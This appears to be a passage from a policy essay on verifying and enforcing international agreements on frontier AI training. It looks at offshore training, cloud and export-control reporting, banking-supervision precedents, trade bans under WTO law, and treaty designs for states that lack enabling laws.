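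A stricter agreement gives companies more reason to train abroad. Renting 20,000 H100s for 117 days, at an assumed $2.50 an hour each, costs about $140 million. If a foreign site cost 10% more, a company would pay an extra $14 million to avoid the reference agreement's duty to declare the run, which makes sense only if it has something to hide. Under the MIRI draft, the company could not train the model at home at all, so $14 million would be a small price for training it abroad.

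Chinese companies have already gone abroad to get around a law. American rules stopped them from buying the most advanced chips, but renting those chips in other countries still seemed legal. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *美眾院出手堵雲端漏洞 阻陸企遠端存取禁運AI晶片* calls offshore renting a common way for Chinese firms to get computing power.

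In one case, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech got access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia through a deal worth up to $100 million, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited in Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after it found its Chinese customer. Each chip was roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, so all 2,300 running at half their peak rate could perform $10^{25}$ FLOP in about 40 days.

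Other evidence is weaker. The Trump administration alleges that Moonshot used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. According to a JPMorgan report cited in the same article, the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8% to 22% in the years after the controls began, but a billing address doesn't show where the chips went.

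These companies could not legally buy the chips at home, so their behaviour is better evidence of how companies would respond to a ban on training than to a duty to declare it. There seems to be no documented case of a company moving a training run to escape an AI safety law, but current laws give companies little reason to do so. The EU act applies to any model sold in the EU, wherever the company trained it, and California's thresholds depend on the size of the run and the company's revenue.

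Many data centres go abroad for ordinary commercial reasons. Energy, land and investors' money can explain the American projects in Abu Dhabi and Visakhapatnam. Johor is a mixed case. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, largely to save power and land, so developers crossed the border to Johor. Chinese demand for rented chips also contributed to the growth there.

### Duties on the parent company

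International law lets a state regulate its own companies' conduct abroad, so a state can order a company to declare its foreign training runs and punish it at home if it doesn't. However, the state's officials may not search a building in another country without that country's consent.

A foreign subsidiary is usually a separate company under the host state's law. Since 2012, American sanctions on Iran have dealt with this by allowing penalties against an American parent company when a foreign firm it owns or controls does business with Iran that would be illegal for the parent itself. An AI statute could likewise make American parents liable for their subsidiaries' undeclared training runs. Congress would have to state explicitly that the statute applies abroad, because American courts otherwise presume that it applies only within the United States.

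This would cover many of the companies most likely to break the agreement, since most frontier developers are American or Chinese. It would miss purely local companies, and joint ventures in which the foreign partner has a minority stake and no control. A parent company could also move its headquarters to escape the law. The United States does not require developers to declare training runs at home, so it has no such rule to extend abroad.

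### What a cloud provider can report

A cloud provider knows who pays for its machines and for how long, so it can report a large job that the customer would rather not disclose. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those renting enough computation to train a powerful model. The department published a proposal in January 2024 but had not finalized the rules when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

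In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes building on such reports, including reports of large foreign computing jobs in data centres that American companies own. Auditors of the largest data centres would also receive anonymised usage records. In one version, they would send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that returned its solution late might be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditors would learn nothing else about its work.

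These duties would not cover a company that trains on its own chips. A customer could also rent through a shell company, or split a run among three providers so that none saw enough to report. An authority that received reports from all three could add up the pieces, but only if the providers reported smaller jobs too and the authority knew that the customers were connected.

### Export licences that follow the chip

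American export controls reach further than company law because they still apply to a chip after its owner sells it. They also cover advanced chips made abroad with American technology. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that such a chip remains under the controls after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign server. A Malaysian trader who resells that server to another country may therefore need permission from the US government, even if neither buyer nor seller is American.

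The remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November applies these controls to renting chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from getting around the limits on chip sales. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that will give certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

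A chip's processing performance is its peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100, that gives

$$990 \times 16 = 15{,}840 \qquad \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}840} \approx 758$$

The limit is therefore about 758 H100s. Running at half their peak rate, they would take a month to perform $10^{24}$ FLOP and more than eight years to perform $10^{26}$. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings.

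The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese company, that change of use needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Exporters must obtain records of how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that data centres run by American companies get no exemption.

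A second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. American companies are exempt from this requirement if their suppliers report every month what they shipped, how much, to where, and who ultimately owns the recipient. These reports will give the US government part of the chip register that Malaysia lacks. Malaysia also plans to collect some of this information itself. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

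None of this would expose an American company that secretly trained its own model in Johor, because the rule covers who gets the computation, not what they do with it. The licence would need other conditions to serve a training agreement, such as declaring large runs, keeping logs and admitting inspectors. The US government has tried broader conditions before. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 offered some companies a single approval to build data centres in most of the world. In return, they had to report to BIS and keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November.

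The remote-access rule may not survive a court challenge in full. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it clear authority over renting. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS can impose every part of the rule.

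Congress may soon strengthen the controls. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would limit remote access by Chinese companies. Another, the Chip Security Act, would make the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. None of the three was law yet. An August 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025) gave the department a year to impose the tracking requirement. If the final text does the same, tracking might not become compulsory until late 2027.

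Without waiting for the law, Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its location-tracking software. It has also told customers that it won't sell to anyone who rents more than half their chips to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Contract terms like these work in a country with no AI law, but Nvidia can change them.

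### The bank that no one supervised

Bank supervisors faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when banks were expanding abroad but each supervisor's powers stopped at its own border. In 1975, after the Herstatt failure, the Basel Committee agreed on a division of work known as the Concordat. No foreign branch or subsidiary was to escape supervision. The home supervisor would watch the solvency of branches. The host supervisor would watch the solvency of subsidiaries and check that both branches and subsidiaries had enough cash to meet withdrawals.

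The Concordat left no one in charge of a banking group as a whole. In 1982 the Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano collapsed after doing much of its foreign lending through a Luxembourg holding company that neither country supervised properly. The Committee revised the Concordat the next year and told home supervisors to monitor a bank's worldwide business as a whole. If supervision in a host country was inadequate, the home supervisor was to extend its own or be prepared to discourage the bank from operating there.

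The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), founded in 1972, still escaped effective supervision. A holding company in Luxembourg owned its two main banks, one registered in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands, while managers ran the group largely from London. Luxembourg supervised the bank registered there, but nearly all of that bank's business was elsewhere, and the supervisor had no authority over the holding company. The Bank of England relied on Luxembourg as the home supervisor. Until 1987 the two banks also had different auditors, so neither auditor saw all the accounts, and managers could hide losses by moving them around the group.

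Several bank supervisors formed a "college" in 1988 to share information about BCCI, but none took responsibility for the whole group. In June 1991 the auditor Price Waterhouse reported widespread fraud to the Bank of England. On 5 July, supervisors in several countries shut the bank, which operated in about 70 countries and owed its creditors more than $10 billion.

In 1992 the Basel Committee issued four minimum standards. A capable home supervisor must oversee every international banking group as a whole. A bank needs the consent of both its home and host supervisors before it opens a foreign office. The home supervisor must have the right to collect information from that office. Under the fourth standard, the host may restrict the bank or refuse to let it open the office if any of the first three is not met. The standards were not legally binding, but a US statute passed in December 1991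 already required the Federal Reserve to approve foreign banks' offices and to consider whether their home authorities supervised the whole group.

### Two data centres under the banking rule

AI training can divide responsibility among even more states. A Chinese company might use a reseller in Singapore to rent an American firm's machines in Malaysia. Each of the four governments could assume another was checking. The banking rule would put one of them in charge, most naturally the home state of the company that owns the machines.

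In this case, if the United States had the necessary law, the American owner would need its approval before opening the Malaysian site and would have to report every large run there, including customers' runs. The American authority could add the Malaysian figures to those from the owner's other sites, which would expose a run split between Texas and Johor. It could also order the owner to halt the run, and would not need the Malaysian police to help. American inspectors would still need Malaysia's permission to enter, but the owner could install monitoring devices on its own machines. If Malaysia prevented the owner from sending its logs abroad, the authority could tell the owner to leave Malaysia, as the 1983 Concordat suggests.

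If a local company owned the data centre, its home and host state would be the same, and that state would lack the law needed to carry out the agreement. The 1992 banking standards let other countries shut out a bank with no capable home supervisor, but a data centre doesn't need to open an office abroad. It does need chips, and often foreign customers, so other states would have to apply their laws to its chip suppliers and those customers.

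Under the November rule, the purchase by INF Tech's Indonesian supplier would now need a licence, both because the chips were going to Indonesia and because the customer was Chinese. The cluster was also more than seven times the size at which the renting limit begins. If the licence included treaty conditions, the operator would have to declare the run and hand over its logs. But no one could enter the building to check, and if the operator lied, Washington could do little beyond refusing it more chips. A local company training for itself on chips it bought years ago might have no foreign obligations.

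### Where foreign law stops

Obeying one state's order may require a company to break another state's law. In the early 1980s, an American grand jury demanded records that the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, held in the Cayman Islands, where secrecy law restricted their release. An American court fined the bank $25,000 for each day of delay, about $1.8 million in all. The court could make the bank pay because it had business in the United States. A local data-centre operator with no American assets could ignore such an order. China restricts sending data to foreign authorities, so a Chinese cloud company would face the same conflict between laws as the bank did.

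Host governments may also object even if their own companies would cooperate. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan tried to block a Soviet gas pipeline by extending American export controls to equipment made in Europe by American subsidiaries and by European firms using American technology. Britain and France ordered companies to honour their contracts. The United States punished some of the firms, then lifted the controls that November. Britain and France resisted even though they were close American allies against the Soviet Union, and a government that had stayed out of a training agreement would have even less reason to give way. It might accept the same reporting duties more readily from an international secretariat than from another state.

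Conditions on new licences also come too late for many of the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips already in use. BIS can demand a licence when the chips' use changes, but someone has to notice the change. It gave data centres that already served Chinese companies 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could fit outside monitors to existing chips, but owners have little reason to agree once they have the chips.

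Finally, a chip maker may not need American permission, or may not ask for it. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" American rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). A Chinese company training in China can disregard that warning. Huawei's supply is small but not negligible. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, each with roughly four-fifths of an H100's peak rate. If Huawei met that target and the chips worked together at half their peak, they could perform $10^{26}$ FLOP in about five days.

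Other American suppliers are also taking market share from Nvidia. JPMorgan estimates that Nvidia's share of future computing deals with leading AI developers has fallen to 39%, from more than 80% in 2023–2025, as developers turn to their own chips and to Nvidia's competitors. American law can still reach American chip designers, but Nvidia's contract terms will cover fewer of the chips that developers use.

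Huawei's chips would matter much less if China joined the agreement and passed its own laws, because it could then attach conditions to their export, as the United States does for Nvidia's. But the current American controls exist to keep computing power away from Chinese companies, so China is unlikely to accept them as a neutral way to verify an agreement unless the licences treat its companies like everyone else's.

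## Can outside pressure get the missing laws passed?

Foreign laws can attach obligations to a chip or a parent company, but only the host state can make it a crime for a local company to carry out an undeclared training run, or give inspectors the right to enter the company's building. Other governments may therefore try to penalize that state if it doesn't legislate. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed plan for doing so, adapted from how governments already police foreign airlines, ships and banks.

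### An organization that certifies states

Under their plan, an International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI and decide which states met them. It would examine a state's laws and its ability to enforce them reliably, much as the FATF rates both laws and results. National regulators would still license and inspect the companies, so a laboratory's secrets would stay with its own government. The plan excludes military and intelligence projects, a large gap for an agreement on training runs.

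In one version of the standards, a state would have to require licences for any model trained with more than about $10^{24}$ FLOP, for companies that do large amounts of training, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Developers would have to give regulators details of the hardware and data before a training run, and data centres would have to turn away unlicensed companies. A small state could ask the IAIO to do the technical monitoring, but it would still need its own law to penalise a company that failed to comply.

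Certified states would put pressure on uncertified states by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include those states' AI, and by banning sales of specialised chips to them. If a company in an uncertified state trained a model and a carmaker elsewhere used it to design brakes, certified states would have to turn away the cars under the broadest reading of the import ban.

The plan's most unusual feature is an optional rule that a state must impose these bans to be certified itself. A government that punishes another for breaking an agreement normally bears the lost sales and diplomatic trouble alone, while everyone shares the benefit, so each government waits for someone else to act. Under this rule, a state that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate. The bans would take effect by default, and governments would have to organise to avoid enforcing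 them.

The same rule could also drive states out of the system. Trager and colleagues worry that if a key state left, others might follow until the bans became voluntary or the agreement failed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certified state does $40 billion of AI-related trade a year with the United States and $60 billion with the other members. If the United States leaves, the certified state loses less trade by staying ($40 billion) than by leaving ($60 billion). But if members that account for $25 billion of its trade then leave too, it loses $65 billion by staying and $35 billion by leaving.

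*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start the organization and let the trade bans draw in others. The bans would have little force at first unless the founders included the largest markets and the main chip suppliers.

### Two plans that rely on chips

Belfield would restrict only exports. His Secure Chips Agreement copies a rule in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that allows exports of nuclear material only to states that accept international safeguards. Parties would refuse to sell large quantities of the newest AI chips to any state that an international AI agency had not found compliant. A state could regain access by fixing its laws.

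The plan depends on chips going out of date. A state can stockpile them, but within a few years its companies will be competing against rivals with much faster ones. The plan also needs few participants, because the supply chain runs mainly through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield thinks these countries would have a selfish reason to take part. Once they had regulated their own companies, they would not want to equip a "compute haven" where competitors could avoid the same rules.

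He would introduce the agreement in four phases, starting with a chip registry based on reports from as few as six companies. Audits and security features on the chips would follow, and suppliers would withhold chips from states outside the system only in the last phase. He expects some smuggling, as well as resentment from large chip buyers without strong AI rules, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Governments have long complained that the nuclear treaty allows some countries a technology and denies it to others, and this agreement would draw the same complaint.

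The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, is much harsher. Members would deny non-parties AI chips and the machines that make them, with rare exceptions. A non-party could still rent monitored chips inside the coalition, though the draft's commentary suggests that members could also cut off these rentals and access to AI models. A party that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

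If trade measures, asset freezes and visa bans failed, parties could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The draft allows such action as a last resort, against parties and non-parties alike, when there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Lacking a law would not by itself justify an attack, but the draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A party without enabling law could therefore be attacked over a company's training run that its officials had no legal power to stop.

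### What treaty law allows

The remedies depend on whether the state has joined. Under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, parties can suspend a treaty in response to a material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Passing the required law a month late would probably not be a material breach, but never giving officials the power to compel declarations probably would be, because the purpose of the reference agreement is to obtain those declarations.

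The other parties can suspend the treaty towards the offender if they all agree. A single party can suspend it for itself if the breach specially affects that party or "radically changes the position of every party". Lawyers usually cite disarmament treaties as the example of the second case, and a limit on AI training would be similar.

Suspension would do little to get a law passed. If the other parties stopped declaring their training runs to a state that couldn't declare its own, everyone would have less information and the state's companies would be no easier to control.

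Countermeasures are more promising. A state injured by a breach may temporarily withhold something else it owes the offender, as long as the response is proportionate and involves no force. In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching passengers to a smaller plane in London on the way to Paris, and US regulators moved to bar some Air France flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators found that the United States was entitled to respond this way. Under a training agreement, a government could restrict an offending state's flights or other privileges until that state's parliament passed the missing statute.

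Neither remedy works against a non-party, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Other states may still take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as refusing visas or aid.

The MIRI draft presents force against non-parties as self-defence under the UN Charter. The Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack, and many governments would not accept that a training run is one. Parties to the draft would also promise not to treat such a strike as aggression, but that promise would not bind non-parties.

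### Would trade bans break WTO rules?

Most trading nations belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules limit bans on imports and exports. Trager and colleagues think the IAIO's bans could comply with these rules. WTO law allows measures necessary to protect human life or health if they do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries, and makes a separate exception for essential security interests. It also favours rules based on international standards, which the IAIO would set.

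To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO judges weigh the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim and how much trade it blocks. They also ask whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Preventing a catastrophe would count as important. The brakes example would be harder to justify under the other parts of the test, since turning away finished cars blocks a lot of trade and does little to make the model safer. Refusing to import the model itself would be easier to defend.

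A dispute over shrimp is probably the closest precedent. An American law banned shrimp imports from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. In 1998 its Appellate Body accepted the law's aim but ruled against how the United States had applied it. American officials had demanded rules essentially the same as their own, negotiated seriously with only some countries, and kept out shrimp from uncertified countries even if it was caught with turtle-safe nets. The United States made the scheme more flexible, and the Appellate Body upheld it in 2001.

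Certifying states can therefore be legal, especially under standards that many governments have negotiated. But the ruling suggests that a company in an uncertified state should have some way to sell its model if it followed every rule. If the IAIO offered one, responsible companies could keep their foreign customers, so they would have less reason to press their government for a law.

The security exception might avoid this problem, because it covers action that a government itself "considers necessary". But WTO panels have limited its use. In December 2022 they rejected the American argument that it covered tariffs on steel and aluminium, because they found no war or comparable emergency. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019, so the rulings had no practical effect. A state shut out by AI trade bans might likewise win its case without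 getting the bans lifted.

### Which treaties have worked?

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of whether treaties achieve their aims and combined the results of the 82 better ones (*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, 2022). Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects that governments intended.

Trager and colleagues cite this as evidence that agreements with a trade component work better. But the finding is about treaties that govern trade and finance, which may succeed because governments and companies already want what they provide. A training agreement would govern AI training and use trade as a punishment, so it would not necessarily work as well.

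Another result of the review supports the plan more directly. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature under the drafters' control that seemed able to improve treaties in other fields. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, therefore recommends them for environmental treaties, among others, though it claims only that enforcement could help.

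The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, shows that trade bans can help agreements on subjects other than trade and finance. It barred parties from trading the main ozone-depleting chemicals with non-parties, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. It also had advantages an AI agreement would lack. Chemical companies developed substitutes they could sell instead, and rich countries paid for poorer ones to switch. A laboratory that wants the most capable model has no obvious substitute for a large training run.

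### How far does the banking comparison go?

Outside pressure got states to pass laws against money laundering. Whether it would work for AI training depends partly on who would apply it. Banks cut off customers in listed countries because those accounts earned little and could bring large fines. Chip companies would give up much more. A sale of 20,000 H100s at $30,000 each brings in $600 million. If half of that is profit and the seller sees a 10% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $3 billion to make an illegal sale unprofitable. Governments would therefore have to order chip companies to boycott listed countries and police the boycott closely.

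Lenders might behave more like the banks did. A large data centre needs customers and regular deliveries of new chips to repay its loans, so they would worry if the host state might lose access to either. That risk could raise the cost of borrowing or stop the project, giving the developer a reason to lobby for the missing law. The pressure would be strongest before the chips arrived. After that, the data centre's owner could keep training on them for years, and a supplier outside the agreement might provide more.

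Governments can also pass a law and not enforce it, as Walter found in Asian banking. Some parts of an AI law, such as inspectors' right of entry, are harder to fake than bank supervision, because inspectors will notice if a guard turns them away. Outsiders will find it much harder to see whether officials check declarations carefully.

Import bans on AI models are also difficult to enforce because the imports may be hard to detect. American regulators check whether other governments meet international aviation standards and can bar the airlines of those that don't, because a foreign plane has to land at an American airport. A model's weights can be sent across a border electronically, and a company in a certified state could use them without telling its customers where the model came from. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that controlling software is harder and would need better methods.

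Even when pressure works, laws take time to pass. A chip ban can start on the day a government announces it, but it doesn't make a parliament meet any sooner. The Philippines took about 15 months to pass its law after it appeared on the first FATF list, and other countries took much longer. In 15 months, the company with 20,000 H100s could complete almost four runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP. The MIRI draft gives parties only 120 days to find their large chip clusters and bring them under monitoring.

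The biggest difference may be how much harm one failure does. If 60 of 80 countries improve their controls on dirty money, criminals probably lose many of their options, even if the other 20 do not. The benefits of a training agreement may not add up in the same way. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, an article on drug-resistant infections that contrasts several kinds of international agreement, observes that in disarmament every state has an interest in every other state's compliance, which explains why such treaties rely on independent inspection.

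Suppose that 25 states host enough chips for a forbidden run, and that each has a 98% chance of preventing one over some period. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them fails is

$$1 - 0.98^{25} \approx 0.40$$

The table shows how the result changes with the reliability of each state. All these figures are invented.

| Chance that each state prevents a violation | Chance of at least one violation among 25 states |
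|---|---|
| 90% | 93% |
| 95% | 72% |
| 98% | 40% |
| 99% | 22% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

Companies looking to break the rules would choose the weakest state, so the least reliable states matter more than the average. If 20 states each have a 98% chance of preventing violations and another five each have only an 80% chance, the chance of at least one violation is 78%. Outside pressure that brought those five up to 98% would cut it to 40%, which is a large improvement but still too high for the ban to be reliable.

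Supporters of these plans have good answers. The calculation is most damaging to the MIRI draft, which rests on the view that a single superintelligence could kill everyone. The reference agreement only gives warning of large runs, and one undeclared run would weaken it without making the other declarations worthless. The FATF was also better at getting laws passed than at getting results, and the immediate problem here is a missing law.

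Chip controls can also reduce the number of states whose laws matter. If only five states had enough chips for a forbidden run, and each was 98% reliable, the chance of at least one violation would fall from 40% to about 10%. A state that refused to legislate might then never host a frontier training run. Limiting its access to chips would be more dependable than persuading its parliament, but would do nothing about states that already have the chips.

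### When the missing law is American or Chinese

The United States and China host most of the large clusters and are also the hardest states to pressure. Trager and colleagues point out that the great powers share an interest in safe aviation and in keeping nuclear weapons from spreading, but their interests in AI diverge more.

In the MIRI draft, the United States and China are at first the only members of the Executive Council, which acts by consensus. Each could therefore block a finding that it had broken the agreement, or a challenge inspection on its own territory. The draft lets a party take protective action without waiting for the council, but it seems very unlikely that one nuclear power would bomb another's data centres because a legislature had not passed a bill.

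Chips offer little leverage over the United States. The Taiwanese and Dutch companies in the supply chain could in theory stop supplying American firms, but their governments depend on the United States for security and their products contain American technology. The European market offers more leverage. If the EU barred models from states without the necessary laws, American laboratories would lose sales and might ask Congress to pass them.

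A similar trade ban helped bring the United States into the Chemical Weapons Convention. Starting three years after the treaty took effect, its parties had to stop trading certain chemicals with non-parties. American chemical companies warned that they could lose about $600 million a year in exports and lobbied for ratification. But the ban applied only to non-parties, so it put no pressure on Congress to pass the missing law once the United States had ratified. The IAIO's bans, by contrast, would continue until a state had passed the law and could enforce it.

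The EU would have to expect retaliation, however. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. A European government that needed American chips for its own data centres might decide that pressing for the missing statute wasn't worth the risk.

The threat to withhold chips has lost much of its force with China because the United States already restricts sales of the most advanced ones. An offer to relax the controls might achieve more. Belfield notes that his agreement would at least give China a way to regain access by proving compliance. But he thinks an AI agency of American allies, without China, is more likely, partly because China objects to the controls and the United States fears espionage. Congress is now trying to tighten the restrictions, so a president who offered chips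 in return for inspections would face strong opposition.

The United States and China can also put pressure on each other by withholding their own cooperation. Beijing could refuse to declare its training runs until Congress passed a law requiring American companies to declare theirs, and Washington could demand the same of Beijing. This would work only if each government wanted the other's information more than it wanted to keep its own runs secret. Smaller parties would have much less to withhold, since few of them have frontier training runs.

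## How can an agreement be written to allow for missing laws?

Some governments would want to join before their laws were ready, and outside pressure to pass those laws could take years to work. Drafters can delay the agreement until the laws are in place, or admit the states without them and limit the harm the gaps cause. No AI agreement has tested either approach, so most precedents come from treaties on other subjects.

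### Waiting for the laws

Negotiators could write the agreement to enter into force only after certain named states have passed the laws needed to carry it out. No government would then have to declare its companies' training runs to a rival that couldn't declare its own, and no state on the list would be in breach from the first day.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. The United States, China, India and Pakistan are among those that haven't, so the treaty is still not in force thirty years later. A rule requiring states to pass national laws before an agreement takes effect would be even harder to satisfy, since a state can ratify long before it legislates, as the United States did with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC).

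Some verification work can start before inspections are allowed. The test-ban treaty's preparatory commission already runs about 300 monitoring stations, which detected North Korea's nuclear tests, but no government can request an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. An AI secretariat could likewise study satellite images and chip sales before it had the right to enter buildings.

Drafters could also make entry into force depend on computing capacity instead of the number of countries, so that no small state had a veto. The 1973 convention on pollution from ships, known as MARPOL, had to be joined by 15 states that together had at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. It still took ten years to enter into force. An AI agreement might start once states hosting 80% of frontier chips had passed their laws, provided that the United States and China were among them. Measuring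 that share would be difficult, because researchers have not yet located most of the chips.

### Joining under a deadline

States could instead join immediately and promise to pass their laws by a certain date, and receive some benefits only after doing so. The convention on trade in endangered species, CITES, has used a version of this since 1992. Its secretariat grades members' laws, and a committee can recommend that other members stop commercial trade in listed species with a state whose laws are inadequate. The secretariat now grades the laws of more than half the members as generally adequate, but dozens of members still lack adequate laws.

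An AI agreement would need to offer benefits that states want enough to pass the missing laws. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* notes that the chemical and nuclear agencies help their members with peaceful chemistry and nuclear energy, and suggests sharing safe AI applications similarly. Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Under the reference agreement, the most valuable benefit would be warnings about other states' training runs. Withholding these would put the most pressure on a government to legislate, but it would also leave that government guessing about its rivals, which the agreement is meant to prevent. Voting rights and technical help are safer to withhold.

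The deadline should apply to a state's first full set of company declarations, because passing a law may change little by itself, as the American delay over chemical plants showed.

The main drawback of giving states a deadline to pass the missing laws is that a state does not break its commitment to pass them until the deadline expires, and its companies could finish several undeclared training runs in the meantime.

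### What can start without a statute

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states can agree to apply a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force. This is called provisional application. A state can normally end it for itself by telling the others that it does not intend to join.

In September 2013, Syria agreed to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally, before the treaty became binding on it on 14 October. Inspectors were in Damascus by 1 October. They could start early because the weapons belonged to the government, so it needed no law requiring companies to admit inspectors. But provisional application did not ensure that the government was honest, and inspectors doubted its declaration for years.

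The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is a closer precedent for handling missing laws. From 1948, governments applied it provisionally and had to follow many of its main rules only as far as their existing laws allowed, so they could begin without waiting for their parliaments. But this arrangement lasted until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, and some laws that conflicted with the rules survived for decades. An AI agreement with the same clause should set a date for the clause to expire.

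Provisional application won't get inspectors into a private data centre if its owner refuses. For those sites, the secretariat could negotiate interim access agreements with the host government and the operator, each covering a named data centre. Nuclear inspectors have long worked this way in India, Israel and Pakistan. These states never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but accept inspections at particular facilities, and all three built nuclear weapons using other sites.

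Interim agreements might cover a larger share of AI computing, because a few very large sites hold most of the chips. An operator might sign one to reassure its lenders or keep its chip supply. Without a statute, the agreement would work only as a contract and bind only the operators that signed it, so it should specify a penalty for refusing entry, such as losing a deposit held abroad.

### Help with the law and with the monitoring

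A model law is a ready-made text that a government can adapt. In *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a statement to the CWC's members, Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues (2025) recommend using model laws together with gap analysis, which compares a country's existing laws with what the treaty requires. They say the best help is tailored to each legal system, and suggest that states which have finished their own laws mentor those that have not. The organisations behind the statement provide this kind of help, so they have some interest in recommending it.

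Model laws cost little to produce, and they make it easier to compare different countries' statutes. But nearly all the CWC members without reported laws already have a draft, and improving its wording won't get it time in parliament.

An AI model law would also need a clause that adopts changes to the compute threshold automatically, because hardly any parliament could amend the law quickly enough. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold at once if delay would be dangerous, and the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

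A state may also pass the law but have nobody to carry it out. In that case it could ask the IAIO, the certifying body that Trager and colleagues propose, to monitor its companies. The state would avoid the cost of building a technical agency, keeping it up to date and protecting its data from hackers. The IAIO could also lend experts to a state that wanted its own regulator. Aviation offers a small precedent. After a 2016 audit found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, the United Kingdom and Singapore provided courses.

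A state that used monitoring as a service would still need a statute, but the statute could be much shorter. Parliament would only need to give the IAIO's staff access to sites and records, set penalties and name the official who could stop a training run.

The main drawback is that secrets could leak. Trager and colleagues warn that the organization's staff could learn valuable training methods, or hackers could steal its files. They expect countries with leading laboratories to monitor those companies themselves. But if an American laboratory trains a model in Malaysia, Malaysia might want the IAIO to monitor the site, while the United States would probably object to international staff examining the laboratory's work.

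### Starting with a small core

A few states could also start without the others. Trager and colleagues think this may be necessary to reach an agreement quickly, and that the prospect of a smaller club could make other governments more willing to compromise on a broad agreement. They expect the club's members to trust each other more with sensitive information, but warn that outsiders might see the club's rules as less legitimate.

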